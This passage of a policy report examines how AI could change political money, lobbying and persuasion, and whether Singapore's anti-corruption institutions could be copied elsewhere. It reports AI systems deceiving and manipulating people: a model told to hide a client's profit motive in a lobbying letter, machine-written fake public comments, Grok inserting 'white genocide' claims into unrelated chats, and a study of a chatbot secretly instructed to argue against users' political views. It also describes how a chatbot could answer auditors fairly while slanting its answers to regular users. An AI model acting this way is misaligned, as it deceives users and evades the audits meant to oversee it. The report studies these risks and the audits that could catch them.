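If these American costs applied in Singapore, a party's team in Tampines, which may spend about US$570,000, could win 5,700 votes at US$100 each or almost 12,000 at US$48. The constituency has 147,904 electors. Every other team could do the same, and cheaper persuasion might help the opposition most, since it has the least money to spend.

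A company could also give one side its software for free. Singapore already counts discounts as donations, so the candidate would have to declare the gift. But at 5 cents a conversation, 100,000 conversations would appear in the accounts as only $5,000.

### Cheaper lobbying and fake comments

*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) was an early test of whether AI could do a lobbyist's work. Nay gave a model summaries of bills in Congress and descriptions of companies, and asked whether each bill was relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1 per cent of 485 cases. Always answering "no" would have scored 70.9 per cent, and the previous version of the model scored 52.2 per cent.

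Nay also had the model write to a bill's sponsor on behalf of a drug company. The first letter warmly supported government negotiation of drug prices, which would probably have cost the company money. He then told the model to protect the company's profits and hide that motive. The second letter asked negotiators to take research costs into account, as a human lobbyist might have.

The models of 2026 are much more capable than the ones Nay tested, and his concerns are now more relevant than his scores. He pointed out that cheap lobbying could help charities and ordinary citizens more than rich companies, which can already afford lobbyists. AI could also weaken the American and Canadian lobbying registers, whose thresholds depend partly on how much time a company's staff spend lobbying. If a model does the research and drafting, more companies could stay below those thresholds. Ireland's register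 avoids this problem because it applies from the first contact.

Well-written letters may also lose their value once anyone can produce thousands of them. Officials would then have more reason to rely on people they already know, which would favour companies that hire former officials.

Public comment periods on proposed rules are easier to flood, since agencies usually have to accept comments from anybody. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student whose work Nay cites, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the government received, and volunteers did no better than chance at telling them from human comments. Weiss then withdrew them.

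Fake comments don't require AI. In 2017 the US telecoms regulator received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, about 50 cents each. The attorney general did not find that the companies knew their contractors were inventing people's support.

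More recent cases also involve false names. New Mexico changed its comment website in August 2026 after reports of fraudulent comments supporting a data centre's air quality permits, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). Bowling's *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments raise* (2026) reports that in October the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, wrote that a "substantial share" of the comments raised concerns. One Albuquerque resident said somebody had submitted comments supporting the project under her name without her consent. Local officials elsewhere have received many apparently fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

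AI makes mass campaigns in public comments harder to spot. Researchers who study these comments, including Tran and colleagues, usually filter out mass campaigns by looking for repeated text, but a model can word every comment differently. Checking that each commenter is a real person would work better, though it would deter some people who have good reason not to give their names.

### Chatbots as political advisers

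A chatbot company already has the voters' attention that a campaign has to pay for. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Those insertions were obvious, but a company could tell its chatbot to favour one side subtly.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well a chatbot could covertly change its users' political views. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who all used the ordinary version for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The others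 kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same subject.

In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, eight weeks of hidden persuasion would have moved the result by about 1 percentage point, an estimate whose margin of error includes zero. The one open conversation would have moved it by an estimated 21 points.

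The hidden version raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up the subject were no more persuaded than the rest. Users also rated the hidden version as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

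The eight-week study by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence so far on what a company could do quietly. Its results are reassuring, but it covers one subject and one method, changing the chatbot's instructions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments with 76,977 people that extra training could make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive. Where such methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. However, participants in the eight-week study were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary users would probably encounter the hidden arguments less often.

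A chatbot has its best chance to influence a user's politics when the user brings up the subject. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. Only about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on how to vote.

Mistakes are more common than deliberate slant. In a test of seven chatbots before the 2026 midterms, 14 per cent of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the non-profit behind the test said the ordinary website gave comparable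 results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers. Such errors can keep people from voting, but they are not evidence that any company favoured a party.

If an AI company did slant its chatbot's answers to favour a party, no donation law clearly treats those answers as a gift. A donation normally needs someone to accept it, and the party might not know about the slant. In the United States, a company that acts independently of candidates may campaign as much as it likes. A company that arranged the slant with a candidate would probably be making an illegal corporate contribution, but investigators would have to prove the arrangement. A country that caps outside spending would have to put a price on the answers, and each costs the company almost nothing to produce.

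Singapore comes closest to covering slanted answers from AI systems, because it defines election advertising so broadly. But it is unclear whether a private reply to one person's question counts as publishing an advertisement. A 2024 law also bans realistic AI-made images, audio and video that show candidates doing or saying things they did not do or say, but it does not cover slanted written answers.

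Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits. A hidden instruction has to affect what the chatbot writes, so outsiders can regularly ask it the same questions and watch for changes. Such audits would have caught Grok's behaviour within hours. They would be less reliable for a chatbot that remembers its users, because it could give fair answers to an auditor's new account and unfair ones to a long-standing customer.

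### The "intelligence curse"

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe a kind of power that AI companies could gain without persuading anybody. They argue that a government that gets its money from AI companies has less reason to look after its citizens. Their argument can be set out in five premises.

1. AI will become able to do almost all paid work better and more cheaply than people.
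2. Companies will then replace their workers, and governments will raise much more of their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI.
3. Governments and companies invest in ordinary people mainly because people earn them money or can threaten their hold on power.
4. When the money no longer depends on people, that motive weakens, as it has in many countries that live off oil or minerals.
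5. Good institutions can resist this pressure, but few countries have them, and a country that taxes AI heavily to support its people may fall behind its rivals.

They conclude that, unless something changes, governments would stop paying for things like good schools, and people would be too poor to make them continue. They do not think this is inevitable.

The premise that AI will replace human workers is a forecast. Drago and Laine expected AI to take longer to master vague tasks that depend on context, and robots to lag behind software. Consistent with that expectation, AI has since advanced fastest in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the results. The argument could hold even if AI doesn't replace all workers, as long as wages become a much smaller share of what governments can tax.

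On the premise about revenue, Drago and Laine would worry if other countries' revenue began to look like that of Norway, where oil supplies about 30 per cent, or Saudi Arabia, where it supplies about 75 per cent. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022.

Ireland already gets more than a quarter of its tax revenue from corporation tax, and about half of that comes from ten companies, many of them American technology and drug firms. This dependence has affected policy, though it has not made the state neglect its citizens, since Ireland still pays for schools and pensions. When the European Commission ordered Apple in 2016 to pay Ireland €13 billion in back taxes, the Irish government went to court to avoid receiving the money, and lost in 2024. It wanted to protect the country's reputation with investors, and Apple did not need to donate to any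 Irish party to get its support.

The third premise is weakest in democracies. Retired people pay relatively little tax on work, yet rich countries spend more on their pensions than on almost anything else, partly because they vote. Drago and Laine accept that votes are a source of power, so they need to explain why votes would lose that power. Perhaps people without an income would struggle to organise, or a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would have less to fear from its citizens. Both are plausible, but neither follows from a change in tax revenue alone.

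Drago and Laine cite mixed evidence for the comparison with oil. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, just above $8,000. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed some rulers to share the wealth. Drago and Laine doubt that such concessions would last if AI made revolts easier to prevent. Other scholars, including Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, dispute that oil makes countries less democratic.

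Norway is the main reason for optimism. It had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. Drago and Laine cite a study which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already strongly democratic did not. This supports their claim that countries should build good institutions before AI wealth arrives.

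Competition between countries could still undermine those institutions. Countries can limit such competition to some extent, as about 140 of them did in 2021 when they agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent. But the United States, home to the largest AI companies, later won an exemption from much of that agreement for its multinationals.

Drago and Laine's proposals include campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws and a more competent civil service. They do not specify which campaign finance rules they favour. They want courts and legislatures to work faster so that they can keep up with a government that uses AI. In case people lose their economic value, Drago and Laine suggest a public fund that owns shares in highly automated companies and pays citizens directly, or a constitutional duty on governments to meet basic needs. They would also ban AI systems from owning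 assets or sitting on company boards.

They also think such reforms would be unstable on their own, because the people who maintain them would be losing influence. So they put as much weight on spreading AI widely and building tools that make workers more productive without replacing them. If they are right, contribution limits and spending caps would help only temporarily, and would have to be adopted early.

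### Do governments depend on AI companies, or the reverse?

Governments already treat some AI companies as important to national security. In April 2026 civil rights and environmental groups sued xAI over the gas turbines that power one of its data centres near Memphis, arguing that the company lacked permits and was polluting neighbourhoods with high asthma rates. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Bode at the technology site Techdirt, the department said that shutting off the power "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" because xAI's technology supports military operations.

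A company that supplies the military can therefore gain a powerful ally in a dispute about air pollution, and neither a lobbying register nor a gift law would have applied. But the case doesn't show how much of the government's help came from its dependence on the company. Bode attributes the help to Musk's spending on Trump's election campaign, and both explanations may be true.

Governments can also force AI companies to obey. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic's gift to Public First Action and its growing lobbying budget did not prevent the order. An AI company with its staff, data centres and customers in one country may find it almost as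 hard to escape that country's government by moving abroad as an oil company, which cannot take its oil field with it.

This power checks AI wealth only if the government uses it for the public's benefit. In China, President Xi Jinping has put a close ally in charge of the commission that oversees the AI sector. In an interview, *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, the political scientist José Kaire explains that the state promotes companies that share Xi's priorities and disciplines more independent entrepreneurs (Kaire, 2026). He suspects that this may create a new elite whose success depends on the leader, who could then safely ignore older rivals within the party.

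A similar but milder risk exists wherever officials can block a product at short notice under few fixed rules. Companies then have a strong reason to stay on good terms with whoever holds that power, through donations, contracts or public praise. Clear laws that apply to every company would give companies less reason to seek favour and still let the government stop a dangerous release.

### What regulators do not know

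Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues pointed out that regulators often depend on AI companies for information about the companies' own products. Public agencies also have trouble hiring people who could check that information.

Election authorities have the same problem. For *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Political Finance Oversight*, a report for International IDEA, Power and Jeong (2026) interviewed officials from nine countries about using AI to police political money. Power and Jeong expect that public bodies will always pay less than technology companies, so they recommend working more closely with companies such as Microsoft. They call this an "uncomfortable necessity" and say any partnership should be fully transparent. An agency that relied on an AI company's software could have to investigate its own supplier's donations.

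AI could still make election invoices much faster to sort. Britain's political parties must submit an invoice for every election expense above £200. Four researchers spent two years sorting the invoices from the 2019 general election by hand. Power and Jeong report that the team then used the results to train an AI tool, which sorted the 2024 invoices in under a week. But the tool is still a research project, and the Electoral Commission can take up to a year after an election to publish all the spending returns.

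Mexico has gone furthest. Its parties must report their spending every 72 hours, and the election authority uses software to match payroll records with what the parties declare. Another tool, Maria, compares suppliers' tax receipts with a national list of election contractors. When staff did this work by hand, they could not check the parties' reports until the election was over.

AI can also connect records that different agencies keep. OpenSecrets, an American non-profit, uses software to recognise the same donor under different spellings and has a person check doubtful matches. Power and Jeong suggest linking lobbying registers to donation records and politicians' business interests, which would help show when a company that lobbies on a bill also funds the people voting on it. Few countries are ready for this, because agencies need money and trained staff, many parties still submit paperwork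 that computers cannot read, and some AI systems cannot show why they flagged a payment.

Software of this kind might have flagged the two Delaware suppliers in Campaign Legal Center's complaint about Leading the Future as soon as the first reports came in. But a warning would not have led to a penalty while the Federal Election Commission lacked a quorum.

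## Could other countries copy Singapore's institutions, and at what cost?

A legislature could enact nearly every rule that Singapore uses to limit money in politics. But countries that have adopted similar laws and agencies have seldom become much less corrupt as a result.

| Singapore's rule | What a legislature would have to do | What the rule relies on in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Officials may not accept valuable gifts from people with business before them, even if they do nothing in return | Add one offence to the criminal code | Investigators who will pursue a minister, and courts that will convict one |
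| Outsiders may buy election advertising only with a candidate's written authority | Change election law (in the United States, the constitution) | Officials who judge fairly what counts as election advertising |
| One agency investigates all corruption | Set up the agency and fund it | Leaders who let it investigate their colleagues |
| Ministers earn high salaries linked to those of top earners | Vote for the money | Voters who accept the cost |

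The gift offence would be the easiest to copy, but it does little by itself. Malaysia and Pakistan inherited the same clause from British India, and neither has Singapore's reputation for clean government. Singapore's own penal code, based on India's, dates from 1871, yet a commission found in 1886 that police officers were taking bribes from illegal gambling dens, according to Jon Quah's *Defying institutional failure* (2009).

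The advertising rule doesn't seem to need a dominant party, since French voters regularly replace their governments under a six-month ban on commercial election advertising. But the French ban also applies to ministers, while Singapore's rule restrains only outsiders.

High pay would be harder to copy. Quah (2022), in *Lee Kuan Yew's role in minimising corruption in Singapore*, points out that the PAP could not afford to raise officials' salaries until 1972, 12 years after it strengthened the bribery law. So high pay can't have started the clean-up. Even the PAP cut ministers' salaries by about a third after its share of the vote fell to 60 per cent in 2011.

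### How Singapore became clean

In 1951 a gang that included three police detectives stole opium worth S$400,000. The unit that investigated corruption was part of the police and had 17 staff. In 1952 the British colonial government replaced it with a separate agency, CPIB, but gave it little power, and its officers could not arrest anyone until 1960.

Before the 1959 election, the opposition People's Action Party (PAP) accused the education minister, Chew Swee Kee, of keeping a political gift in his own bank account. A commission of inquiry found that he had received about S$700,000 from abroad, meant for his party, and had spent part of it on a house and mining shares. The PAP won 43 of the 51 seats and formed a new government, which passed the Prevention of Corruption Act a year later.

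Quah gives most of the credit to the character of Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister from 1959 to 1990. The election may also have been a reason, because a party that had won votes by exposing a minister who misused foreign money would have badly damaged itself by tolerating the same thing. If so, its early determination came partly from political competition, which Singapore has had much less of since.

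Quah's 2009 study, which uses figures from 2005, compares Singapore's anti-corruption agency, CPIB, with those in Hong Kong, Thailand and South Korea. He concludes that political will mattered most, and that Singapore and Hong Kong also had an easier task because they were small and rich. Singapore has only one layer of government, so no provincial politicians can protect their friends.

| | Hong Kong | Singapore | Thailand | South Korea |
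|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency staff | 1,194 | 81 | 924 | 205 |
| Residents per member of staff | 5,863 | 53,086 | 69,481 | 233,171 |
| Agency spending per resident | US$12.14 | US$1.79 | US$0.36 | US$0.37 |
| Could it investigate cases? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Staff numbers can't explain why Singapore did so much better than Thailand, because the two agencies had similar numbers of residents per officer. Wealth can't have been a condition for starting either, because Singapore's income per person was about US$400 a year in 1959. Political will is hard to test because Quah measures it largely by an agency's budget and staff. A better test is whom a government lets its agency pursue. In 1975 a Singapore court jailed a PAP minister of state, Wee Toon Boon, for four and a half years for taking bribes from a property developer, and Iswaran's conviction shows that Singapore still prosecutes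 ministers.

### Hong Kong's version

In 1973 Peter Godber, a senior Hong Kong police officer under investigation for his unexplained wealth, used his police credentials to avoid passport control and fled to England. Angry protests followed. In February 1974 the colonial government took corruption cases away from the police and gave them to a new body, the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC). Within a year the agency brought Godber back to Hong Kong, and a court jailed him for four years.

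Johnston (2022), in *It takes a whole society*, argues that the agency succeeded because it won the public's help. It paid for television dramas, school lessons and neighbourhood clubs, and it promised to protect anyone who reported a bribe. The share of people who gave their names when making a report rose from 35 per cent in 1974 to almost 72 per cent by 2002. The agency could also lose the public's help. After the government granted a partial amnesty to corrupt police officers in 1977, reports fell from 3,189 in 1974 to 1,234 in 1978.

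CPIB has had a different attitude to public involvement. A paper giving the agency's view, in the *Sixth International Training Course on Corruption Control* run by UNAFEI, a United Nations-affiliated institute in Japan, credits an honest government with its success and calls any civil movement against corruption "an affront" to it. This approach worked in Singapore because the government was serious about fighting corruption. A country that copied it and then elected worse leaders would have no active public to defend the agency.

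### What happened to the copies

Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission (KPK) is the best-documented failure, though it worked well for years. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, describes it as "very loosely modeled" on Hong Kong's agency. The KPK could tap phones without a warrant, and it won a 15-year sentence against the speaker of parliament. A 2018 ranking put its legal powers and resources above those of every other anti-corruption agency in the world, according to *The relationship between anti-corruption agencies, robust enforcement and economic development* (Jenkins, Maslen and Bak, 2021), a review for Transparency International.

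The KPK's targets fought back. In 2015 the KPK named a candidate for national police chief as a suspect, and the police responded by opening cases against two KPK leaders (Meilasari-Sugiana, Endro and Negara, *Corruption Eradication in Indonesia*, 2024). In 2019 parliament passed a law that put the KPK inside the executive, made its staff civil servants and required it to get a new supervisory council's permission for surveillance. In the first 11 months of 2020, 38 people left the agency. Its chief, a police general, later faced charges of extorting money from a former minister. Transparency International's Indonesian branch rated the KPK's independence at 83 per cent in 2019 and 28 per cent in 2023 (Indoleft, *KPK's independence, integrity and performance plummet after 2019 KPK Law revisions*, 2023).

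Meilasari-Sugiana and colleagues blame the cost of politics as well as the law. Local leaders prefer candidates who bring money, which Indonesians call a political dowry, and businesspeople lead or have close ties to nearly all the major parties. The politicians who voted on the KPK's powers therefore had reason to fear it. The agency also had to cover a huge archipelago from one office in Jakarta.

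South Korea modelled its anti-corruption agency on Hong Kong's, but the National Assembly refused to let it investigate cases. Thailand's agency could investigate, but its nine commissioners resigned in 2005 after the Supreme Court found that they had abused their powers by raising their own pay. The agency had about 7,000 cases pending, and some expired before new commissioners took over.

These failures are typical. Jenkins and colleagues describe a study that compared corruption ratings in 99 countries in the ten years before and after each set up an anti-corruption agency. It found no significant improvement. Mungiu-Pippidi (2018), in *Seven Steps to Control of Corruption*, reports the same for a wider set of reforms. Countries that adopted restrictive party finance laws made no more progress on corruption than countries that did not.

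Such averages may miss an institution's effects. Governments often create an agency during a scandal, when ratings are likely to be falling anyway, and the ratings change slowly. The ratings also measure corruption, while a spending cap is mainly meant to limit lawful influence, so a cap could work without improving a country's rating.

Mungiu-Pippidi argues that anti-corruption agencies fail where favouritism is the normal way to get a contract or a job, because the investigators, judges and ministers all belong to the same system. Where favouritism is the exception, as in Britain and Canada, enforcers only have to catch people who break an accepted rule. Indonesia's experience is therefore a poor guide to what a gift offence would do in those two countries. They would also have less to gain from a powerful single agency, since Denmark has none and usually ranks as less corrupt than Singapore.

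Croatia is a more encouraging example for competitive democracies, because its anti-corruption bureau secured the conviction of a former prime minister. The country was negotiating to join the European Union when it set up the bureau, so outside pressure may have played the role that Quah attributes to political will. Tomic (2025), in *Breaking Through Political Barriers*, warns that legal independence alone rarely protects an agency, since a government can still influence appointments informally or intimidate staff. He recommends training the heads of agencies to build public support, which is close to what Johnston thinks saved Hong Kong's agency.

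### The cost to critics

A successful copy could still do harm. The argument has five premises.

1. To keep a rich outsider's money out of elections, a state must restrict political spending by outsiders in general, including groups that oppose the government.
2. In Singapore, ministers, or officials who answer to them, decide which groups and messages the restrictions cover.
3. A governing party can reach voters through its public office and news coverage, while its critics depend more on outside help.
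4. The restrictions therefore cost critics more than they cost the government, even if officials apply them fairly.
5. If officials apply them unfairly, voters will struggle to find out, because the government holds most of the evidence.

It follows that rules that keep AI money out also help the governing party to stay in power.

Canada caps spending by third-party campaigners, which keeps out very large spenders but still lets a civic group pay for advertisements criticising the government during a campaign. A country could adopt that cap instead of Singapore's requirement for a candidate's consent, and most critics of its government would hardly notice. The cost of copying Singapore's rule comes mainly from banning independent advertising altogether.

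Under Singapore's foreign interference law, FICA, the home affairs minister can order online platforms to block material if he suspects that someone published it on behalf of a foreign principal and he thinks the public interest requires it. Appeals against such orders go to a special tribunal, and the ordinary courts can review only whether the minister followed the correct procedure. The Workers' Party wanted the High Court to hear appeals instead.

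The government replies that these cases can involve secret intelligence and that a Supreme Court judge chairs the tribunal. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister who introduced the law, told Parliament that it would not stop Singaporeans from expressing their own views. Foreign governments do run covert campaigns. Chong accepts this, but points out that investigative reporting did much to bring about Australia's 2018 foreign influence law, and says that Singapore lacks the protection of such reporting.

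On the fifth premise, the government has a good record. Quah finds no sign that it has used CPIB against its opponents, and in a 2002 survey, 70 per cent of respondents called the agency's investigations fair and 6 per cent unfair. Critics have better evidence from a 2019 law that lets ministers make people attach official corrections to online posts. The first four orders went to two opposition politicians, an opposition party and a website hostile to the government. Iswaran, then the communications minister, called this a coincidence.

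The main danger in copying Singapore's anti-corruption agency is that a later government might use it against political opponents. In 1998 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, used the country's anti-corruption agency to speed up an investigation of his deputy and rival, Anwar Ibrahim. Hong Kong's agency, the ICAC, also enforces election law, which now makes it a crime to publicly urge people not to vote or to cast blank votes. The agency arrested three people over blank-vote posts in the 2021 election, according to the South China Morning Post. The 2025 election was the second in which only candidates deemed "patriotic" could stand, according to The Independent. The ICAC reports that a court jailed a man for two months for reposting a call not to vote in it. In August 2026 a security guard received a suspended sentence for a comment urging blank votes (ICAC, 2026).

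Singapore's defenders can fairly say that Beijing caused these changes, not the agency's design. But this also supports the critics' argument, because the agency's legal powers and decades of public trust did not stop a new political order from using it for a new purpose.

### Is a dominant party easier to win over?

A party that expects to win needs donors less. In 1985 Lee Kuan Yew defended high ministerial pay in Parliament partly by saying that nobody believed his party, the PAP, had "spent money to get into this House". Its members had no campaign debts to repay, unlike an Indonesian candidate who has paid a political dowry. A company also can't frighten the PAP with the super PAC Fairshake's method, because it would have to find a rival with a realistic chance of winning and could not buy its own advertisements.

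On the other hand, the few people a company has to persuade are likely to stay in office. Chong lists favours that would never appear in election accounts, such as help getting an official's child into a selective university, or publicity for a spouse's business. A company could offer these favours years after the decision it wanted. In a competitive system, it would have to worry that the next government might examine the records.

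Malaysia shows how much that fear matters. One coalition governed from independence in 1957 until 2018. In 2015 it emerged that about US$681 million had gone into the personal bank accounts of the prime minister, Najib Razak, who called it a Saudi donation. He replaced the attorney-general during the investigation, and the successor cleared him. Courts convicted Najib only after voters removed his coalition. Singapore has never had a change of government to test its record in this way.

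Long rule may still help an honest government sustain its anti-corruption agency. *Five success stories in combating corruption* (Quah, 2017) covers Botswana, Hong Kong, New Zealand, Rwanda and Singapore. When Quah wrote, only New Zealand had elections that regularly changed the governing party. But he chose these places because they had succeeded, and many parties that ruled for as long, including Malaysia's, were corrupt.

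The answer also depends on whether the company wants to stop a bill or get one passed. A company trying to stop a bill for a compulsory safety test has many chances in Washington, where a committee chair, 41 senators or the president can usually block it. In Singapore the company has to persuade the government to drop the bill, because otherwise Parliament will almost certainly pass it. A new law in the company's favour is much harder to get in Washington, as the failed attempts in Congress to restrict state AI laws showed. A Singaporean cabinet that agreed with the industry could put such a law through Parliament in weeks.
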